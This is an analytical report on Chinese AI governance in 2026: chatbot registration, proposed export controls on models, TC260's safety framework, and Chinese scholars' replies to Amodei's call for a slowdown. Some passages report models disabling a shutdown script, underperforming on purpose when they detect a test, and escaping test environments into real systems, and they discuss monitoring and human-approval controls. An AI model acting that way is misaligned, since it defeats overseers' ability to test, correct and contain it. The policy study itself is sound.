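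A pass mark of 90 percent is sensible for awkward questions, because officials can have the company correct a chatbot's unacceptable answers later. It would make little sense for questions about biological weapons, where a single good answer to the wrong person might be a disaster. Under the 2024 standard, companies should be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and should watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. But the standard prescribes no test for any of these risks, and a company can register without showing that it has checked for them.

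The company also does most of the testing itself, using questions it has chosen. Officials check its work, and they have good reason to check political answers thoroughly, since a chatbot that insults the leadership would embarrass them. They have less reason, and perhaps less expertise, to look for hidden hacking capabilities.

### What the review does not reach

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. Zhipu could train a model to rewrite its own code, or DeepSeek could use a model to develop its successor, without registering anything. Amodei and the American signers worry most about this use of AI to improve AI, and a review at public release comes too late to slow it down.

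Some uses of open weights also fall outside the rules. The rules cover services, and somebody who downloads a model in Brazil and runs it there is not using a service in China. A Chinese company that builds its own public chatbot on an open model must go to the regulator, but private users of the weights do not have to. Hajdari also reports that the reviews do not cover changes people make to a model after its release.

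The labelling rules have the same gap. Since September 2025, China has required companies to label AI-generated text, images and video, which a company can do on its own service. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run an open model locally can leave the labels out, or remove them if the developer has built them into the model.

A general AI law could fill these gaps, but China still had none at the start of 2026. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its list of planned legislation in 2023 and again in 2024. In 2025 it dropped the draft and promised only to work on laws for the "healthy development" of AI. Legislators instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, supports research and calls for better risk monitoring.

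Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a more ambitious model law in 2023. It would have required companies to get a licence to develop or provide AI for any use on a high-risk list. Such a rule could stop a project before training begins, unlike the registration system or the Cybersecurity Law. The model law has no official standing, and version 3.0 of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, is not binding either.

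### Beijing considers closing the best models to foreigners

In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and the state planning agency attended. The report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relied on three people familiar with the talks.

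They discussed open and closed models, as well as models the companies had not yet released. One source said the officials also talked about treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence and limiting who may fund AI start-ups. Two sources thought the restrictions might apply only to future models. Nobody had decided whether to introduce them.

The officials were thinking partly of their own safety. Two sources said the authorities were deeply worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. Washington had also just temporarily cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's strongest models. A government that saw this may well conclude that it should keep powerful models for itself as national assets.

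Chinese legal experts had discussed how such a system might work at a round table in May. A journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised their three-tier proposal. Companies would only have to register basic open-source tools, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would either not be released publicly or be available only inside China.

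For an open-weight company, a limit on foreign access is close to a ban on openness, because nobody can keep published weights inside China. DeepSeek could still sell a closed model to customers in China, but it would lose the openness that Liang considers a form of restraint and that Liu gave as his reason for staying. Tang would also have to give up his promise of openness.

Beijing presents open models as a gift to poorer countries that cannot afford American ones. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* pointed out that restricting foreign access could undermine that message. Chinese companies would also lose the foreign programmers who test and improve their models for free.

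### What came of it

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export freely. The draft is milder than the July reports suggested. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs, and technology that is already public would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on computers abroad.

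The licence would apply to the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists them:

- The company used at least 10^26 operations, the single calculations that a chip performs, to train the model.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
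- The model ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compared the conditions with existing models. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the first limit. Only four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. No model from DeepSeek or Zhipu had, but Zhipu's GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion, would be over the limit, as would the model of 5 to 10 trillion parameters that Alibaba has announced. The top-ten condition is vaguer and could cover a fairly small model that is merely popular, because the draft counts usage as well as capability.

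The limit of 10^26 operations also appears in American rules, including President Biden's 2023 order and a California safety law. If the two governments wanted to agree on a slowdown, they would need a common measure, and they already share this one. However, the Chinese limit restricts only exports, so a company may train a model of any size and use it in China.

The most important exception is for open models. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reported that the Ministry of Commerce promised "automatic licensing" to support open-source AI, which means a company can go ahead with an export as soon as it has registered it. If the final rules include automatic licensing, Moonshot could publish a successor to Kimi K3 as soon as it registered the model.

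Some of the proposals do concern dangerous capabilities. The draft would ban the export of AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if it is capable of attacking critical infrastructure or defence systems. AI that helps to find weaknesses in software would need an export licence once it passes certain tests. Tang has advertised a model that searches continuously for such weaknesses, so Zhipu might one day need a licence to export it. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the controls should prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

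This part comes closer to a safety limit than anything else that binds Chinese AI companies, because its legal effect depends on what a model can do. But officials wrote it to protect China's security and technology. The rule would not apply to a dangerous model that a company kept in China, and its exemption for published technology could cover the most dangerous case, in which everybody already has the model.

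### A registration duty that already applies

The licences are still a proposal. The public could comment until 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a draft. But the ministries also imposed a temporary duty from the day of the announcement. Until the new catalogue is final, a company must register before it exports any of the listed technologies. Lawyers at Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing firm, say this duty covers licensing model weights to foreigners.

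The announcement leaves unclear whether publishing weights for anyone to download counts as an export. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have registered as a precaution. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that both companies had registered for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

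The same account assured companies that they could "continue with their commercialization efforts as usual", as Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. So the summer's talks have not closed any Chinese model to foreigners so far. But they have given the state its first reason to expect a form before a company sends a leading model abroad. Officials could also stop granting automatic approval, and a company could find this out shortly before a planned release.

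The draft may have sped up some releases. It would exempt technology that is already public, so companies have an incentive to publish models above the limits before the rules are final, as ChinaTalk pointed out. Anybody designing a slowdown faces the same problem, because companies will hurry to exceed a threshold if governments announce it months before it applies.

### How companies behave when the state can refuse

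Chinese companies have already been through one delay that applied to all of them. Baidu presented ERNIE Bot, the first Chinese rival to ChatGPT, on 16 March 2023, but had to limit it to invited users while the government wrote and introduced its rules. Baidu opened the chatbot to the public on 31 August, more than five months later. Zhipu and MiniMax were also in the first group of companies to get approval.

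This delay was longer than the hypothetical three-month delay to Kimi K3. The companies withstood it because the rule also held back their Chinese competitors, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. None of them had to trust a rival's promise to wait. Their experience is the best evidence so far that a Chinese company would find a limit set by law easier to accept than one it sets itself. However, the government delayed only public launches, and the companies kept training models during those months, probably with more time for it.

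In April 2026, the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered their exports within a week. By contrast, the Seoul commitments have not led Zhipu to announce a threshold on its own, and no Chinese company has cited the Alliance's commitments or the Shanghai framework as a reason for delaying a model. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the models may not yet have been dangerous enough to reach a sensible red line, and too few tests have been published for outsiders to tell.

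The rules have also been fairly easy to obey. A company that makes its chatbot avoid certain political subjects loses few customers in China, where every competitor must do the same, and registering an export takes some paperwork. None of these rules has required a company to own fewer chips or train a smaller model. Compliance is less certain when a rule would limit a company's access to chips. If the "non-compliant" chips that Liang mentioned to investors break Chinese rules, then even a company under close official attention was willing to disobey to get computing power.

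A binding limit on training would therefore test the companies much more than anything they have faced. It would also be harder to enforce, because officials can check a chatbot by asking it questions but would have to check training inside the data centre.

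## Beijing's priorities and its answer to the call for a slowdown

The Chinese government answered Amodei's first essay within two days. On 14 September 2026, the Foreign Ministry and a state newspaper criticised the American call to slow down. The same day, a government committee published guidance warning that AI had begun to improve itself and might advance too fast for people to control. Whether these positions are consistent depends partly on what Beijing wants from its AI companies, which is mostly that they spread useful AI through the economy and stop depending on American chips.

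### What the state wants from AI companies

The main policy is AI Plus, a programme to add AI to existing industries and public services. The State Council launched it in August 2025 with the target that new kinds of smart devices, agents and other AI applications reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In a January 2026 safety report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology described the hoped-for result as a flywheel, in which innovation leads to applications, which stimulate more innovation.

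AI Plus rewards companies for getting products into use quickly, which is different from making the best model more capable. A hospital or tax office may care more about a model that is cheap, reliable and connected to its records than about one that is more capable. Companies could probably meet much of the 2027 target with existing models, so a limit on frontier models would not necessarily ruin the programme.

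AI Plus may even slow frontier research while chips are scarce. In a hypothetical example, a company uses 70 of its 100 chips to serve customers and 30 for research. If use grows by a fifth and the company can't buy more chips, serving customers takes 84 and leaves 16 for research, about half as many as before. Lin Junyang made a similar complaint in January, saying that Alibaba's Qwen team used most of its compute to serve customers.

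The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has a similar emphasis. In its recommendations for the plan, adopted in October 2025, the Communist Party called on China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. It also asked for progress in AI's basic theory, better AI laws and ethical rules, and "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Research has a place in the plan, but a company that passed up building applications in order to work on AGI would not be doing what the Party most clearly asks for. Liang Wenfeng and Tang Jie have both described their companies as making roughly that choice.

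Even so, the state-backed AI fund invested in DeepSeek in June. The investment was less than 0.3 percent of the company's valuation, but it carries voting rights, which give officials a direct way to learn about DeepSeek's plans and comment on them. Officials could use this access to ask for faster progress, more work on Chinese chips or, in principle, caution, but no public evidence shows which they have asked for.

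The Chinese state slows frontier training most clearly through its chip policy. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs had told its agents not to let in Nvidia's H200 chips, and that officials had told technology companies to buy them only if necessary. Later that month, it reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for some large companies. Officials had also encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips in 2025, but the attempt failed and delayed a model. But the policy also gives Chinese chipmakers customers who find the faults in their products, which may speed up the whole industry in a few years.

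Beijing has already accepted some delay at the frontier for a purpose it considers important. It did the same in 2023, when it kept chatbots from the public for months while it wrote rules for them. Its answer to the American call for a slowdown is therefore unlikely to be based on a belief that AI must always advance as fast as possible.

### The replies of September 2026

The Foreign Ministry speaks for the government. The state newspapers China Daily and Global Times are less formal, and their editorials usually give a harsher version of the official view. All three replied to Amodei within a week.

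Global Times was the first to respond to the call for a slowdown. Mint quotes its editorial as saying that the essay's true aim was to curb China's AI with technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies". The editorial also argued that removing China from global innovation would make loss of control over AI more likely.

On 14 September, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the proposed slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Guo answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would serve nobody, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The same day's China Daily editorial called the agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" and compared their proposal to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

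Guo was milder the next day in a longer statement, reported in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He noted the remarks from the American industry and said that AI was developing at an incredible speed. He said governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", with the United Nations in the main role, and that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. He did not say in either set of published remarks whether AI should slow down.

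The fullest version of the case against Amodei appeared on 18 September in Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Its reporters interviewed Chinese analysts, and all of those they quoted were critical. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- The leading companies profit if everybody slows down, because their present lead then becomes a lasting barrier. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, said they were changing from racers into rule-setters.
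- Audits and safety tests cost money. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established leaders could absorb the cost while smaller companies struggled, so the rules would slow the followers most.
- Amodei wants to combine the slowdown with chip controls and measures against distillation, which apply to China and not to his own company.
- The companies do not behave as if they believed their own warning. Anthropic had agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, and tens of billions more elsewhere. OpenAI had released a new flagship early that month.
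- Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public. The essay came out a day after reports of the plan, and Zhang thought it could make slower growth look like responsibility.

This is a serious argument, and not only Chinese officials can make it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everybody to slow down. American companies have also used fear of China to their advantage before. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump that America "must win the AI war". The investor Marc Andreessen called a Chinese victory his greatest worry in an essay against safety regulation.

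### How the charges compare with Amodei's essay

The best-supported charge is that Amodei wants to keep China behind, because he says so in the text. He wrote that if "CCP-associated projects" (those connected with the Chinese Communist Party) pulled ahead, they could dominate democracies militarily. In a policy paper in May, four months before he proposed a slowdown, Anthropic said that America's task was now largely to avoid squandering its advantage.

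But if Anthropic already wanted to hold China back in May, without a slowdown, then its means of doing so is the chip controls, not the slowdown. A slowdown by itself gives up part of the American lead, a loss Amodei accepts within limits. A company that only wanted to preserve the existing order could have asked for the controls without calling for a slowdown.

China Daily also complained that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Amodei's third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, and he wrote that the steps need not follow strictly in order. But in the second step, democratic countries would set the standards without Chinese companies, and the essay devotes far more space to restricting China than to talking with it. The New Indian Express columnist counted three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing.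 China Daily's comparison with a club therefore wrongly suggests that Amodei would shut China out entirely, but it is fair about who would write the rules.

Amodei was no more inviting in interviews. He told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). The only treaty he thought likely was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and he said of it, "Even the Chinese don't want that". Shultz objects to the word "even", and to the essay's claim that Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", since this implies that nobody in China cares about those risks. The guidance that TC260 published two days after the essay is evidence against the broad version of the essay's claim, but the failure of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish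 safety frameworks supports a narrower version.

The charge about the companies' behaviour was stronger in September than later. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training, so buying more computers was compatible with his proposal, but Global Times could still cite the Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed work on its next model and OpenAI had cancelled a release. These decisions set both companies back, although neither gave up its lead.

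The idea of pacing AI development had been spreading through the industry since well before the share sale, which counts against a coordinated play. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Altman as saying that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, and more than a thousand employees had signed their statement in July. The companies may still have chosen the moment with investors in mind.

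Global Times quotes David Sacks, Trump's former adviser, among others. He described the slowdown as "a regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules that suit it. Sacks is an odd source for the newspaper to cite, because he opposes a slowdown in order to keep the United States ahead of China. If Washington followed his advice, the race would become harder for China.

On the whole, the Chinese critics are right about the terms of Amodei's plan but less convincing about his motive. The plan would serve Anthropic's interests in several ways, but it might also reduce a real danger. Karpf, who distrusts Amodei, agrees that companies racing for market share are likely to produce the worst outcomes, but he thinks somebody outside the industry should set the pace.

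### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The guidance of 14 September followed earlier versions published in September 2024 and September 2025, and was not a reply to Amodei. Officials released it at the opening of the annual Cybersecurity Week in the eastern city of Jinan. TC260, the national committee that wrote the standard for reviewing chatbots, also wrote the guidance. Twenty-six research institutes, universities and companies helped, according to OhmyNews, and the Cyberspace Administration of China guided the work.

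Companies don't have to follow the safety framework, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise products, as Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). According to OhmyNews, the framework usually shapes national standards, which then shape the rules that companies apply in each industry. A company that ignores the framework may therefore face the same demands later as mandatory rules.

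The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains the passage closest to the American debate. The framework says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It adds that whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control "demands attention and vigilance", in the translation used by The Straits Times.

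The committee has become less tentative about this danger with each version. In 2024 it wrote only that one could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources, copied itself and competed with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 2025 it added that such an AI might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In 2026 it wrote that self-improvement had begun.

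The drafters also take recent accidents seriously, listing reported cases of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, performed badly on purpose when they detected a test, or broke out of a closed environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. They name no companies, but the last case matches what OpenAI's agents did in July. In August, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, The Straits Times reported.

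### What TC260 asks of developers

Most of the new material is about agents. OhmyNews compares the framework's appendix on them to the way a company manages its staff:

1. Each agent gets its own identity, so that people can trace what it did.
2. It receives only the permissions it needs for its task.
3. A person must approve high-risk operations.
4. When an agent retires, the operator withdraws its credentials and stops any process it has left running.

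An agent that books business trips, for example, would need access to a calendar and a travel budget but not to the payroll. Under these rules, a mistake or a hijacking could waste the travel budget but should not affect anyone's salary.

In May, the cyberspace regulator and two other agencies had already issued guidelines for AI agents. Under these, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users keep the final decision. China has also begun to draft a compulsory national safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first in the world.

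TC260 identifies the same weaknesses in open models as Zhipu later did in its framework. It also criticises closed models, because outsiders struggle to audit safety rules designed by a single company. It lists poor synthetic data as a data risk because such data can make models worse and amplify their errors. Zhipu would have to solve that problem first, since its self-training plan begins with a factory for synthetic data.

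The framework also covers much that has little to do with losing control of AI, including ideological security, the loss of cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. OhmyNews says the Chinese drafters focus on what a model does, whereas American lawmakers focus on how powerful it is. The difference is not absolute, since TC260 also grades risks by a system's level of intelligence, but it explains why the framework says much about permissions and little about limiting capability. None of its five general principles restricts how fast a developer may improve a model.

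The rule on human approval could still slow development in one case, when an AI system changes its own code. Suppose Zhipu's self-training system proposed 200 such changes a day and engineers could check only 20. If every change needed approval, the system would improve itself at no more than a tenth of the speed. This is close to what Amodei wants from his limit on recursive self-improvement. However, regulators would first have to treat such changes as high-risk and apply the rule inside the laboratory, which China's registration system for chatbots does not cover.

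### Whether Beijing is consistent

Beijing can consistently share Amodei's worry about AI and reject the slowdown he proposes, because those who agree on the danger may still prefer better safeguards to slower development.

Officials call their approach "coordinating development and security". The word for security, *anquan*, here covers both safety and the security of the state. TC260 writes that development and security deserve equal weight, but in the same sentence it calls innovation and development the "first priority" and risk prevention the starting point and the goal. Taken literally, these statements conflict. In practice, officials encourage companies to develop AI quickly, let them try new uses in supervised trials where mistakes are allowed, and promise to act promptly if something threatens the public, the state or human survival.

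Beijing also sees falling behind as a danger. TC260 lists foreign export controls among the security risks of AI, because another country can cut off the supply of chips and software. On 13 September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. An official who believes this will not see a slowdown as the cautious choice, because it might reduce the chance of losing control of a Chinese model while leaving China longer without good defences against American ones.

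Amodei reasons in much the same way. He supports a slowdown only up to the point where China would overtake the United States, because he considers a Chinese lead a grave danger. Chen sees the American lead, which already exists, as a grave danger too. By Amodei's own rule, a country that is already behind should not slow down at all, which gives Beijing a good reason to refuse.

Beijing's position is weakest in its response to the speed of AI progress. TC260 warns that models may improve faster than people can foresee, but it relies mostly on measures suited to slower change. Permissions and human approval may work well for agents that engineers understand. If models really do improve that fast, though, the rules may be out of date before officials finish writing them, and even prompt action may come too late. TC260 also promises to study common rules for catastrophic risks, which suggests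 that the drafters know something is missing.

China's leaders may also consider the danger fairly distant. One passage in a long document is not strong evidence of what they fear most. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", and Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, warned on 1 September about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. These statements show that concern reaches the top of the government. But while Beijing accepted slower training to build up its own chip industry, it has not yet done so to keep AI under control.

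Amodei also could not offer Beijing a deal on behalf of the American government, so Guo and the newspapers were dismissing a businessman's proposal. Mint reported that Trump had called the fear of AI "a hoax" and suggested that critics of AI were helping China. The China Daily editorial attacked Amodei at length but concluded that the two countries "should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it pointed to the talks planned for later that month.

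### A Chinese organisation and an American hotline

China's own proposal for international rules is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang suggested it in July 2025 at a conference in Shanghai, where China wants to base it. By September 2026, TC260 was calling it an authoritative and open platform through which countries should coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Singapore was considering an invitation to join what a Straits Times headline called a "China-led AI bloc", presumably the same organisation.

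The organisation addresses the complaint about the club by letting China help write the rules, but it does not settle how fast AI should be developed. Poorer countries that join are likely to want access to models, chips and training more than limits on AI companies, since they have no such companies themselves. The United States, where most frontier models are made, has little reason to accept standards from a body that its main competitor founded.

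Talks between the US and Chinese governments are more relevant to a slowdown. Before Xi visited Washington on 24 September, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, urged the negotiators to discuss loss of control over AI and to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of its development. It did not expect a treaty but thought it would be foolish not to test whether China was willing.

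The summit produced a smaller result. Axios reported that on 25 September the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement a day later called the dialogue simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The two governments were to hold the next exchange by November.

The channel could be useful even if the two countries agree on nothing else. If another swarm of American AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might well take it for an attack by the American government, given Chen's warning. Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it was an accident and help to stop the agents. China could do the same if a Chinese model escaped. Neither country would have to let inspectors into its data centres.

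The governments could agree on a hotline so easily partly because each decides for itself what to report. A New Indian Express columnist recalls that the 1963 nuclear test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water but not those underground, which other countries could not reliably detect. The speed at which a company improves its models is even harder to observe from outside. A hotline avoids this problem, but it also allows a government to hide an embarrassing accident by not reporting it.

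Over time, honest accident reports might change what each side is willing to accept. If Beijing learned in detail about several serious accidents, some with Chinese models, that would probably do more for a slowdown than further essays from Anthropic, because Chinese officials might come to see the speed of development as a danger to China and not just an American talking point.

By early December, the two governments had announced no agreement on the pace of AI, and the United States had tightened its limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. Some Americans were also losing interest in a deal. ChinaTalk argued in December that the United States could probably slow down and still keep its lead, so it might not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

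## The Hong Kong forum of December 2026 and Chinese scholars on slowing down

On 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman published their latest essays, three senior Chinese scholars discussed the proposed slowdown on a panel in Hong Kong. Two rejected it, and the third warned that AI companies may not know in advance when a model will become dangerous. Other prominent Chinese scientists have publicly called for slower development or firm limits, and some of their demands go further than Amodei's.

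### The panel

The three spoke at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which Tsinghua University organises with partner universities. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted the 2026 forum. The previous year's was in Melbourne, according to Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025 Opens* (2025). The South China Morning Post reported the discussion the next day. The fullest later accounts, by the Free Press Journal and by Faisal (2026) in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, rely on that report, so one newspaper selected most of the remarks discussed here.

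Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He did not want restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another", and thought regulators should focus on making AI trustworthy. He made an exception for systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals.

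Gong Ke is executive director of the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies. *From digital to embodied intelligence* (Lin and Chen, 2026) describes him as a former president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations. He wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. His model was civil aviation, where companies keep innovating under strict safety rules, and he called for mandatory reporting of incidents. He described AI as an engineering system that people have built, not an uncontrollable natural force.

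Xue Lan, dean of both Schwarzman College and the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua, moderated. He cautioned that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, in *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, adds that Xue thought recursive self-improvement had already begun, and that better ways to oversee models might be preferable to slowing down.

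### What Gao's exception would cover

Gao's exception overlaps a good deal with what Amodei wants to limit. Developers shape a model's goals largely through its training data and rewards. In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system would choose both for its successor, so it could change its successor's goals. If Gao counts the successor as part of the same system, he would restrict this. He would probably also restrict the last step of Tang Jie's plan for Zhipu, in which a system rebuilds its own code without being held back by human engineers.

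Gao would probably not restrict an AI that writes faster kernels for DeepSeek, because people still decide what the kernels are for. He would also have no obvious reason to stop Alibaba from training its model of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Amodei's plan to pace frontier development in general could delay both. Gao and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about models that are becoming more capable in the ordinary way and have not yet shown signs of escaping control.

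The exception for systems that go beyond their design is harder to apply. An engineer designs a bridge to carry a certain load, but the developer of a language model does not specify most of its abilities in advance. OpenAI, for example, did not design its agents to break into Hugging Face. Read broadly, Gao's exception would cover most of the industry, since nearly every frontier model could exceed its design, but a narrow reading would cover almost nothing until after an accident. In the published remarks, Gao does not specify which he meant, or whether he wanted a ban, a licence or only closer supervision. A ban on self-improving systems would be stricter than the speed limit Amodei proposed.

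### What an aviation model would involve

Gong mainly objects to who would set the pace. Amodei and Altman don't claim the right to set it alone, since both have asked for government action, but they would have a large influence on a law based on their proposals. Many Chinese commentators are more suspicious. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports Chinese experts' view that the Americans who want to slow down and those who oppose a moratorium share the aim of containing China.

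Aviation is a strict model, though. Regulators can take years to certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, and they can ground it later. When two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, China's regulator was among the first to ground the type, in March 2019, and most countries kept it grounded for well over a year. Faisal reports that Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new AI capabilities, and wants an American safety body to have the power to block unsafe jumps. If Chinese officials applied aviation rules literally, they might hold up a frontier model for longer than Amodei would.

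The comparison with aviation also has limits. Nobody can yet calculate what a large model will do in a new situation the way engineers can calculate the forces on a wing. A regulator can ground a dangerous aircraft, but no one can recall every copy of an open model. And because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, certification would have to begin inside the laboratory to prevent a similar accident.

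The strongest part of Gong's proposal is mandatory reporting. He wanted China and the United States to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents must be reported through their new incident channel. Each government can now decide this for itself. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, because near misses reveal weaknesses before anybody is hurt. An AI near miss might be an agent that gets out of its test environment but does no damage. A company has an incentive to keep such a case quiet, so a voluntary system would probably miss many of the most useful reports. However, the Free Press Journal called the channel's status unclear. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng apparently held no follow-up meeting on it at the November summit of Pacific Rim economies in Shenzhen.

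### Why Xue's warning is a problem for Gao

Gao's exception works only if someone can tell which systems could exceed their design or change their goals. Xue doubts that even the developers will know this in time. His warning also applies to Altman and Brockman's capability thresholds and the Shanghai framework's red lines if companies act only after a model has crossed them.

Suppose a dangerous skill doubles every four months, and a company tests its models for it every four months. A model that scores just below the limit in one test could be at almost twice the limit by the next. The skill would grow by a factor of only about 1.4 (the square root of 2) between tests if the company tested every two months, or if it kept the four-month schedule but developed the skill at half the speed.

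So better monitoring can in principle serve the same purpose as a slowdown, which supports the preference DonanımHaber attributes to Xue. But this assumes that the tests work. Some models have reportedly performed badly on purpose when they recognised a test, and testing them twice as often would not help much. Slower development would at least give people more time to notice the problem in some other way. Thorough tests also take time, so a company can't keep shortening the interval between them.

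Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, made a similar point in Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026). Researchers usually find and repair weaknesses after a system is built. Dong called this "increasingly inadequate" because more capable models may bring new weaknesses after the old ones are fixed, and failures are becoming more damaging. He wanted developers to build in safety from the start, and in the published interview he did not ask them to slow down.

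In March, Xue had spoken about AI agents at a government forum in Beijing and described the kind of oversight he favours. He cited an evaluation in which 36.8 percent of 3,984 "skills", or add-ons, for the agent program OpenClaw had security problems. According to the China Development Research Foundation's *Symposium on AI Governance* (2026), he wanted regulators to pay more attention to what AI does than to what it writes, and to replace fixed controls with boundaries that they adjust over time. He also wanted people to be able to check, interrupt and trace an agent's actions. These measures suit agents already in use, but they would limit a model in training only if regulators also applied them inside the laboratory.

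### Zeng Yi's argument for slowing down

On 12 February 2026, seven months before Amodei's first essay, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". It carried excerpts from an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The interviewer, Peng Fei, is a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Zeng argued that developers should "slow down a bit" and make AI safe first, because rushing for results could put humanity in irreversible danger.

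Zeng distinguishes AGI, which he treats as a tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence, from superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect. He fears that even a small difference between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe. Developers now teach a model human preferences largely by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for the kind they prefer. Zeng expects this method to fail with a superintelligence, and would like the system to develop empathy and altruism of its own. Nobody knows how to bring that about, so his argument gives a clear reason for delay.

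DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng describes AGI as a model that learns a job as a new employee would, which is closer to Zeng's idea of a tool. Zhipu's Tang Jie describes it as capturing the sum of all human intelligence, which sounds more like Zeng's superintelligence. Zeng could therefore accept much of DeepSeek's present work and still want Zhipu to slow down before it reaches its goal. DeepSeek would become a concern for him later, when its models begin to develop their own successors.

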